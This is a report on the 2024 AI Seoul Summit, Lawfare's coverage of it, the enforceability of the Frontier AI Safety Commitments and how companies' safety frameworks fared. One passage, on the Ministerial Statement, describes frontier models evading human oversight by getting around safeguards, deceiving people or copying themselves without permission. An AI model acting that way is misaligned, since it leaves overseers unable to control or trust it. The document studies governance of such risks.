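# Lawfare on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

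## The Seoul summit and what Lawfare published about it

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments agreed on three joint texts, and sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety promises. One of the texts was a plan to link AI safety institutes, the publicly backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, has covered parts of the summit and its results in articles, a research paper and podcasts, usually while discussing something else.

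### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The series of summits began six months earlier, on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the UK brought officials, executives, researchers and a few civil society groups to Bletchley Park. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an overview by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the results. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a call for cooperation on safe AI. The US and the UK each announced an AI safety institute. A panel of experts took on a scientific report about the risks of AI, and its interim version came out as the Seoul summit opened. The participants also wanted a follow-up every six months, which is why the Seoul summit came so soon.

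Both meetings concentrated on frontier AI. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), defines the term as used at Seoul to mean highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Under this definition, a model that counted as frontier AI in May 2024 no longer counts once newer models have clearly overtaken it.

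On the first day of the Seoul summit, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK chaired a virtual session for leaders. According to the programme, which the UK government published as *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the hosts planned to ask a limited number of participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises. On the second day, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, and the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul. The programme provided for representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations, alongside people from industry, universities and civil society. One session dealt with AI safety and the work of the institutes. The other, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs and disinformation. South Korea also ran a separate event, the AI Global Forum, at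 the same place on the same day with mostly the same guests.

The Seoul summit was smaller than the one at Bletchley. The organisers billed it as a "mini summit", and attendance was down. CSIS found some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda had diluted the focus on safety. Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, a news digest from the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that civil society was much less represented than at Bletchley and that most of the non-governmental participants came from large AI developers. Few outsiders were therefore there to question the companies when they made their promises.

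China took part only in the second day. As at Bletchley, the hosts invited it to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session. In its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government confirmed that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. China did not sign the ministers' statement, but a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

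Further summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. By then, participants writing for Brookings, a Washington research organisation, saw the agenda shifting from safety towards the spread and adoption of AI.

### Four documents, two kinds of signatory

Governments signed three of the four documents that came out of Seoul. Companies made the promises in the fourth.

| Document | Date | Who signed | What it is |
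|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Leaders' statement of shared aims for safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | Annex to the Declaration, with the plan for a network of AI safety institutes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Voluntary promises on severe risks from frontier AI |
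| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Ministers' statement, including work on thresholds for severe AI risks |

The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). A day later, ministers from all ten countries signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as did seventeen more countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

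The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names the sixteen companies. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. In February 2025 the UK government added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a research non-profit that works on testing frontier models, counts four later additions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

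The safety framework is central to what the companies promised. It is a published document in which a company explains how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. The company is also supposed to use it to set risk thresholds, the levels at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it were reduced.

Readers most easily confuse the two kinds of signatory on the subject of thresholds, because ministers addressed it as well. At the close of the summit, Donelan distinguished their roles, saying that companies were to set thresholds of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries were to work together on where risks become severe. No minister in Seoul committed to withholding a dangerous model, nor did OpenAI commit to founding a safety institute. The leaders mentioned the companies' promises in the Declaration, but only to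 "note" them, which in diplomatic usage stops well short of adopting them.

### Lawfare's coverage

The Lawfare Institute publishes Lawfare in cooperation with Brookings. Between May 2024 and June 2025, the site ran at least seven pieces relevant to the summit's outcomes. None is about the summit itself, so none amounts to a Lawfare verdict on it. Lawfare publishes far more on AI, and some of that work may well discuss Seoul too.

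The most direct account of the outcomes comes from a *Lawfare Daily* podcast of 25 February 2025 about the Paris summit, which had just ended (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025). Kevin Frazier, a law professor who hosted or wrote most of the seven pieces, asked Courtney Lang of the technology trade association ITI to recap the earlier summits. From Seoul, Lang mentioned the companies' safety commitments and the Statement of Intent, in which a smaller group of governments planned to work together on AI safety. She left out the Declaration and the Ministerial Statement. Frazier added that more countries had set up AI safety institutes after the first two summits. The exchange lasts only a minute or two, and neither speaker asked whether the companies had kept their commitments. It still suggests what someone close to the industry remembered about Seoul nine months later.

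In *Chips for Peace*, an essay of 10 July, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the US and its allies use their hold on the supply of advanced computer chips to bring other states into a shared system of AI safety rules. The essay opens with a photograph from the Seoul summit, but O'Keefe writes little about the event. O'Keefe mentions once that South Korea had hosted the second summit and cites the Seoul Declaration twice, as a sign of growing openness to cooperation and as an example of states forming a common view of catastrophic risks. O'Keefe does not mention the companies' commitments or the institute network. The essay is Lawfare's main text on the Declaration, and it treats the Declaration as evidence of governments' attitudes without examining its terms.

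O'Keefe discloses in the essay that they used to work at OpenAI, one of the sixteen companies. According to the author's note, they spent four and a half years there in policy and legal roles. By July 2024 O'Keefe was research director at the Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay on its site. The OpenAI connection is worth knowing about, though the proposal doesn't favor the company, since O'Keefe wants states to regulate frontier developers, including OpenAI.

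Frazier interviewed O'Keefe about the essay on *Lawfare Daily* on 26 July 2024 (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024). Frazier had a connection to declare too, having once been a summer fellow at O'Keefe's institute. O'Keefe said it was reasonable for people to be sceptical of industry voices. Neither of them mentioned Seoul. Like the essay, the conversation bears on the Declaration only through the question of how states might harmonise their safety rules. It touches on the work of the safety institutes once, when O'Keefe called for institutions that could better measure what AI systems can do.

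Lawfare published *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* on 24 May 2024, two days after the summit closed. Tort law lets people sue for harm that others cause them. In a passage that CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, reproduced on its site, the article warns against relying entirely on corporate self-regulation for the safety of frontier AI. Some companies might take weak precautions or none, others might fail to update their practices as the technology advances, and one careless company could weaken its competitors' reasons to be careful. The passage concerns self-regulation in general and does not name Seoul, but the objection also applies to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are a form of self-regulation.

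Lawfare has given more attention to the institute network. Frazier (2024) argued for an international AI research body in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations*, a research paper that Lawfare released on 3 September, with the particle physics laboratory CERN and the UN's climate science panel as possible models. Lawfare also ran a companion podcast. Frazier's published summary does not mention Seoul or the network, but both the paper and the Statement of Intent are about countries doing AI safety science together.

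In a *Lawfare Daily* podcast episode of 11 June 2025, Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025) examined what AI safety institutes do and how they test models. The guest, Christina Knight, gave an insider's account, having helped to build the US AI Safety Institute. She had been a senior policy adviser there and had worked on joint testing with its foreign counterparts before moving to the company Scale AI. Knight defined an AI safety institute as a scientific office backed by and attached to a government, but not necessarily a regulator. The episode does not mention the Seoul summit, but of these Lawfare pieces it comes closest to a first-hand account of anything planned there.

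Lawfare's more recent items on frontier AI are less closely related to the Seoul summit. In December 2025, Frazier and Withers (2025) discussed AI and cyberattacks on *Scaling Laws*, another Lawfare podcast. By July 2026, Lawfare had published an article on what it called the Trump administration's "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Licensing has some bearing on the companies' commitments, since it gives a government partial control over whether a model is released, while the commitments left that decision to the company.

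### Enforceable and meaningful

Two questions help in judging any of the four documents. One is whether it is enforceable, meaning that a court, a regulator, a treaty body or another state can compel a party to keep its promise or penalise a breach. A company's promise not to release a dangerous model, however firmly worded, is unenforceable if nobody has the power to act when the company breaks it.

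The other question is whether the outcome was meaningful, which here means there is evidence that it changed what companies or governments did. Ministers' praise on the day and the number of signatures do not count as evidence.

Whether a promise can be enforced is separate from whether it changes behaviour. Suppose a tenant signs a lease that forbids pets. The landlord could take her to court over a dog, but she is allergic to dogs and never meant to own one, so the clause changes nothing. She also tells her neighbour that she will stop practising the trumpet after nine in the evening, and she does, although no court would hear a case about it.

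The second question is harder to answer because it requires some idea of what would have happened without the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published safety frameworks following the Seoul summit, but METR dates the first of these documents to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Some companies had started on their own, so the number of frameworks is not enough to tell how many of the others needed a summit to prompt them.

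The answer to the first question can also change over time. A legislature can make the substance of a voluntary promise binding by writing the same duty into a statute, even if the promise itself is never amended. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly build companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements. A regulator may then be able to act on a breach, but only under the statute and only against companies it covers.

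## The Seoul Declaration: what governments agreed

The Seoul Declaration is a political statement of nine paragraphs, and no court or treaty body can hold a government to it. Its verbs are the best guide to how much each government took on, and the leaders did not use "shall", the word that usually imposes duties in treaties. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) gives the full text, along with the annex and the ministers' statement of the next day.

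### What the leaders signed

In the third paragraph, the leaders "recognize" that developers of frontier AI have a particular responsibility, but they only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They also "continue to focus on supporting" a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process.

In the fourth paragraph, the leaders "support" existing efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", so a government could satisfy this paragraph without founding an institute. They also "welcome" the Statement of Intent, the annex on cooperation in safety science. Welcoming signals more approval than noting, but it creates no duty either.

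Elsewhere they "call for" more international cooperation, "advocate for" policies that match rules to risks, and "aim to" work through bodies such as the UN, the G7 and the G20. It is hard to see how a government could break any of this. The firmest wording is in the seventh paragraph, where the leaders say they "will actively include" a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations about AI governance. This is the only thing in the Declaration they say they will do. The Declaration sets no deadlines, requires no reporting and has no procedure for dealing with a signatory that ignores it.

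### The ministers' plan for thresholds

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is more specific about danger and names two ways a frontier model could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

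The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify risk thresholds for such models. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, but no government had to adopt the proposals. The ministers also did not specify what a government would do about a model that crossed a threshold.

The technical work was also hard. A usable threshold for biological weapons must specify how much help counts as "meaningful". If a model explains why a laboratory step keeps failing, and a good textbook would have explained the same thing, officials in two countries could easily disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold. Michelle Donelan, for the UK government, nevertheless presented the Seoul agreements as the start of "phase two of the AI safety agenda", in which countries would take "concrete steps".

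Because China did not sign, a threshold agreed among the 27 signatory countries and the EU would not have covered Chinese developers. A Chinese developer could have released a model beyond the threshold without its government breaking a commitment.

### O'Keefe's reading and "Chips for Peace"

In an essay published seven weeks after the summit, O'Keefe took a more hopeful view of the Declaration, citing it as a sign of openness to cooperation and as part of an emerging consensus on catastrophic risks. O'Keefe considers such a consensus the first step towards effective regulation.

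The Declaration supports the first claim, which is modest. The second goes further than the Declaration, which refers only to a "broad range of risks" and never uses the words "catastrophic" or "severe". The Ministerial Statement, which discusses weapons and models that escape oversight, would have been better evidence, but O'Keefe does not mention it.

O'Keefe's own proposal, "Chips for Peace", goes well beyond declarations. It takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out a bargain on nuclear technology. On the podcast about the essay, Frazier and colleagues discussed why to start with chips. Frontier AI needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. Computing power requires advanced chips, which are physical objects. A few countries friendly to the US control the supply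 of these chips, so their governments can set conditions for supplying them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips.

Members of the scheme would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold frontier AI on its territory to common standards. O'Keefe suggests testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and leaving those without any to national policy. Monitoring the biggest users of cloud computing would show governments who the frontier developers are.
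- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from AI would help the others, especially in the Global South, with subsidised access to models, local computing capacity or cash. This would compensate members for the burden of regulation and give them a reason to join.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would keep high-risk systems away from non-members. They would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, coordinate export controls, and perhaps build restrictions into the chips themselves.

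Frazier asked whether this was neocolonialism, with the US again telling the rest of the world to trust it with a powerful technology. O'Keefe took the charge seriously and said it was the reason for putting benefit-sharing ahead of nonproliferation. O'Keefe added that without the scheme, rich countries would keep most of AI's gains while everyone bore the risk of a catastrophe. But O'Keefe was also "really not sure" what benefit-sharing would look like in practice, and the answer to Frazier's question depends heavily on that.

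O'Keefe does not expect states to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. A central organisation would issue standards, and members would write them into their own laws. Four means of enforcement would keep members to their commitments. O'Keefe does not compare the Declaration with these four means, so the comparison below is this report's own.

| Means of enforcement | In Chips for Peace | Nearest equivalent in the governments' Seoul texts |
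|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Experts from the central organisation check whether members comply | None; ministers saw a role for outside evaluations, but of AI models, not of governments |
| Peer evaluation | Members assess one another | None; in the annex, governments intend to "report progress" on safety science |
| Pressure from powerful members | The US and others use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy against lapses | Ordinary diplomacy, with no agreed standard to appeal to |
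| Loss of access to chips | The group can expel a member and cut off its supply of frontier hardware and software | None; signatories receive nothing that the others could withdraw |

The leaders put no rule in the Declaration precise enough for an inspector to check compliance, so it falls short even before the question of enforcement. The ministers' thresholds could have become such a rule, which makes them the part of the Seoul texts closest to what O'Keefe wanted.

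Governments already use access to chips as leverage, though not in the way O'Keefe proposed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a US rule that divided buyers into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy the chips, and a large group fell in between. In May 2025, shortly before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal it. One government's controls can disappear with a change of president, which is a decent argument for the kind of formal, shared system O'Keefe had in mind.

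O'Keefe acknowledges several weak points. Nobody yet knows whether states could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, or how well checks built into chips would withstand a well-resourced adversary. Arms control regimes have persistently struggled for money, and this one would need a lot. The nuclear analogy is also imperfect. Restricting chips would be a much bigger imposition than restricting enriched uranium, which has few uses, because people rely on chips in phones and game consoles. Nuclear inspection also took decades to develop.

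Two more of O'Keefe's doubts are about the members. The scheme works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments police them in good faith. A government that builds its own models, or depends on a national champion for its security, has good reason to enforce the rules leniently. And if China builds its own chip industry, exclusion becomes much less effective unless China is part of the agreement. Frazier asked what gave O'Keefe confidence that legislatures would act at all. O'Keefe did not claim to be optimistic and hoped to be proved wrong.

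### Did innovation and inclusivity dilute the safety agenda?

Critics argued that by adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, the hosts of the Seoul summit had given up what made the Bletchley meeting different from the many other international gatherings on AI. As late as April 2024, according to CSIS, sceptics expected a diminished and largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley.

The texts give them some support. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and seven of the thirteen paragraphs in the main body of the Ministerial Statement are about innovation and inclusivity. Ministers covered low-power chips, small businesses and digital literacy as well as biological weapons.

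CSIS replied that the summit had achieved its goal of keeping up the momentum from Bletchley, citing the growing number of countries that were founding AI safety institutes and had agreed to link them. This is a good answer to the charge of irrelevance but a weaker one to the charge of dilution, since the institutes were part of the safety agenda and might have spread just as fast without the extra topics.

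The fullest argument against mixed agendas came after the Paris summit, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that combining extreme risks, economic opportunity and social harms in one process would confuse issues that are better understood separately, set their supporters against each other and water down the results. He wanted a narrower process on security risks, partly because the US was more likely to accept one. Yet he counted Seoul as progress on Bletchley's aims and placed the break from them in Paris.

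### The turn at Paris

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. In the Lawfare podcast recorded afterwards, Frazier and colleagues treated it as a change of direction. Courtney Lang thought France had deliberately moved the conversation from safety to opportunity, partly to show off its own technology companies, and had succeeded. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, listed global governance as one of five themes. Safety specialists saw the change as dilution, but Givens, who had been one of about five people from civil society at Bletchley, credited the French with letting in far more of the people AI affects.

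Givens, who was in the audience for US Vice President JD Vance's speech, said Vance dismissed worries about safety as hand-wringing and criticised three European technology laws one after another. Sixty-one countries signed the closing declaration, but the US and the UK did not. Lang said the UK had found it too vague on global governance and too thin on national security. Lang explained the US decision by noting that the administration was only weeks old and had not yet worked out its AI policy. RUSI's commentary mentions another explanation widely discussed at the time, that the US disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity.

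Both governments had signed the Seoul Declaration nine months earlier, but it gave no one a way to object when they did not join its successor. Givens spoke of a "scary vacuum" when the US goes silent on AI governance, and expected other countries to continue without it. Lang concluded that universal rules for AI, which had felt a little more tangible at the earlier summits, were now unlikely.

Givens cautioned against seeing the Paris summit as a complete failure for governance and named some "points of light". One followed up on the Seoul Declaration, in which leaders had promised to keep supporting the Hiroshima code of conduct. The code had lacked any way of checking on companies, and in Paris the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a framework for companies to report on it consistently. However, the G7 had asked for the framework, and the OECD launched it on the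 sidelines of the summit. Canada and Japan also signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, a stronger kind of instrument than anything agreed in Seoul.

### Agreement between states since Paris

Governments do not appear to have agreed on any risk thresholds, either by the ministers' own deadline or since. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the statement the Paris organisers had prepared contained no firm commitments and only briefly acknowledged Bletchley's aims. The official programme had no room for company safety frameworks, where thresholds would matter most, so people discussed them in hotels around the city.

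The US and the UK were again among the endorsers at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Ninety countries, including China, endorsed the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The endorsers include 25 of the 27 countries that had planned thresholds in Seoul, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The text contains nothing about thresholds, frontier AI or severe risks. It mostly "takes note" of voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI.

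Fortune (2026) judged the week strong on investment but "thinner on binding commitments". Analysts had predicted this, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and attributed it to the broad agenda and the vague promises of earlier summits, including Seoul's. Support is probably wide largely because the text requires so little.

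In September 2026, after three days of direct talks in Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that they had agreed on one point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans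 in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The talks include China, which did not sign in Seoul, but they have produced no common standard for judging frontier models.

Britain wants to try again with a larger group. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be negotiated during the UK's presidency of the G20, whose members include the US and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

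Ministers at Seoul had already endorsed much of this, including human oversight and outside evaluation. Prompt incident reporting would require more of developers. The compact is still only a proposal, and the announcement includes no risk thresholds and no penalties for countries that break their commitments. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham will host the Manchester summit in November 2027, although Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought that timetable could shift dramatically.

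## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments: what sixteen companies promised

The governments postponed setting risk thresholds, but the companies promised to set their own and publish them in safety frameworks before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company would judge its own models.

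### The signatories

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. Two are from South Korea (Samsung Electronics and Naver) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Three days before the Paris summit, MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more had joined: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

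The additions brought the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. DeepSeek, whose model had startled the industry that January, was not among them. But it and other Chinese firms had made similar promises in China in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw this as a move towards Western practice.

### The eight paragraphs

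The text published by the UK government has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V are about managing risk, VI is about accountability, and VII and VIII are about transparency.

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | How far the wording leaves it to them |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | They assess before and during training "as appropriate" |
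| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is to them | Home governments give input "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how they will find and apply safeguards | They choose the safeguards |
| IV | Follow set procedures when a model reaches a threshold, and stop in the extreme case | They judge whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | No minimum amount |
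| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | They decide what is enough |
| VII | Publish how they are carrying out the promises | They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance | They explain this "if at all" applicable |

Paragraph IV is the most demanding. Companies may continue with a model "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay under their thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk under those thresholds, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company therefore picks the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. But under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a company that publishes only vague thresholds is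 breaking its promise.

In the text before the numbered paragraphs, the companies said their approaches "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. They also reaffirmed eight existing practices, including red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. These practices closely match the eight promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

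### Could a regulator punish a broken promise?

No regulator oversees the commitments, and the companies accepted no penalties for breaking them. US consumer law may still offer a way to enforce them. After seven AI companies made the White House promises in July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce them by treating a broken public promise as deception. Press reports and advocates had stressed that the promises were voluntary, but the FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the US. State authorities have nearly identical powers.

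The argument carries over to Seoul, where the companies also made their promises in public. To win, the FTC would have to meet three tests from its 1983 policy on deception, which the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) set out in comments to the agency in 2026. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC must judge it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices.

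Suppose a company's framework sets a threshold for how much help a model can give with biological weapons. The company's tests show that a new model exceeds the threshold, but the company releases it anyway while still claiming on its website to follow the Seoul commitments.

The FTC would have little trouble finding a statement. Kelley Drye notes that blog posts and promises in public forums count, as do advertisements. Some companies have also repeated the promise. On its page about the Paris summit, OpenAI connected a planned revision of its framework to its "commitment to the Seoul Framework".

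It would be harder to show that the statement misled anyone, because of the words "they assess". The company could reply that it had assessed the remaining risk and found its safeguards adequate. The FTC would then have to show that the assessment was not genuine, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. Kelley Drye responds to such hedging that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". That standard would help the FTC against a company that had skipped the assessment, but much less against one that had been too optimistic.

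Materiality is also uncertain. The FTC often presumes that explicit claims are material, but ICLE, which wants to limit the agency's reach over AI, points out that courts may dismiss a general boast as puffery. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft emails may not care about a threshold for biological weapons, but a hospital or bank might, especially if the AI company had used its framework to win the contract.

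Even a successful case would punish only the misleading statement, and a company can avoid that risk by openly withdrawing the promise before it releases the model. The FTC appears not to have brought a case over a Seoul promise so far. It has lately applied its deception powers to a different issue, proposing a policy in July 2026 on companies that make their AI systems less accurate without telling users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) warns of uncertainty for companies trying to reconcile federal and state law with their own responsible-AI commitments.

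Lawfare's article on tort law suggests negligence suits as a different legal route. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), connects such suits to voluntary promises. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, a developer that skips the tests could lose a negligence case even if it never promised to run them. But a suit can succeed only after someone has been harmed, which is a serious drawback for risks as severe as a pandemic.

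### The case against voluntary promises, and for them

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, from May 2024, called the commitments useful as one layer of defence, but objected that companies could break them without serious consequences and that the profit motive would weaken them. It argued that the AI safety movement should put most of its political effort into binding law, and suggested legal duties for chip makers and cloud providers, much as O'Keefe did in Lawfare two months later.

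A reader commented under the newsletter that breaking a promise has more serious consequences than this implies. Employees and regulators notice hypocrisy, and shareholders in a listed company can sue if it misled them. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures.

Several supporters expected laws to follow. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was then advising xAI, said the promises helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety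 commitments*.

Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, argued for starting with voluntary promises. Airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations before regulators made them compulsory. Trying a practice first shows legislators whether it works, which matters when nobody yet understands the technology well enough to write good rules.

Wildeford also saw that AI might not follow the same path, because aviation had decades to develop its standards and AI may reach dangerous capabilities in a few years. Companies under competitive pressure can also drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did with its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Wildeford therefore wanted stronger measures soon. So did the Center for AI Safety, so the disagreement is mostly about how much effort the voluntary stage deserves.

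### Who published a framework

Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and Google DeepMind updated its own. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). The fuller version came six months late, in August 2025. Gallagher was writing about the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies.

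The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and six of the sixteen received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had not published one, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Among the later signatories, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks, but MiniMax and 01.ai had not. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai) had therefore published one.

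Not every published framework included the promise to stop. METR listed nine of the twelve frameworks as having conditions for halting deployment and eight as having conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear on both lists (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and Cohere appears on neither.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

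The low scores partly reflect the standard used, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. These caveats do less to explain the more specific findings. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to what competitors had already released. This wording often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

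*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies did after making an earlier set of promises. It divides the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to the sixteen companies that signed, counting only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

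The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good reasons not to publicise its security arrangements.

This study tests a different set of promises, made by a different group of companies, only nine of which were original Seoul signatories. It covers the practices that the signatories reaffirmed in Seoul, but not thresholds, frameworks or the promise to stop. It could not show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour.

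### What happened when models reached the thresholds

xAI provides the clearest test, because it used a number. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It had also left itself room in the framework, which METR quotes as listing thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

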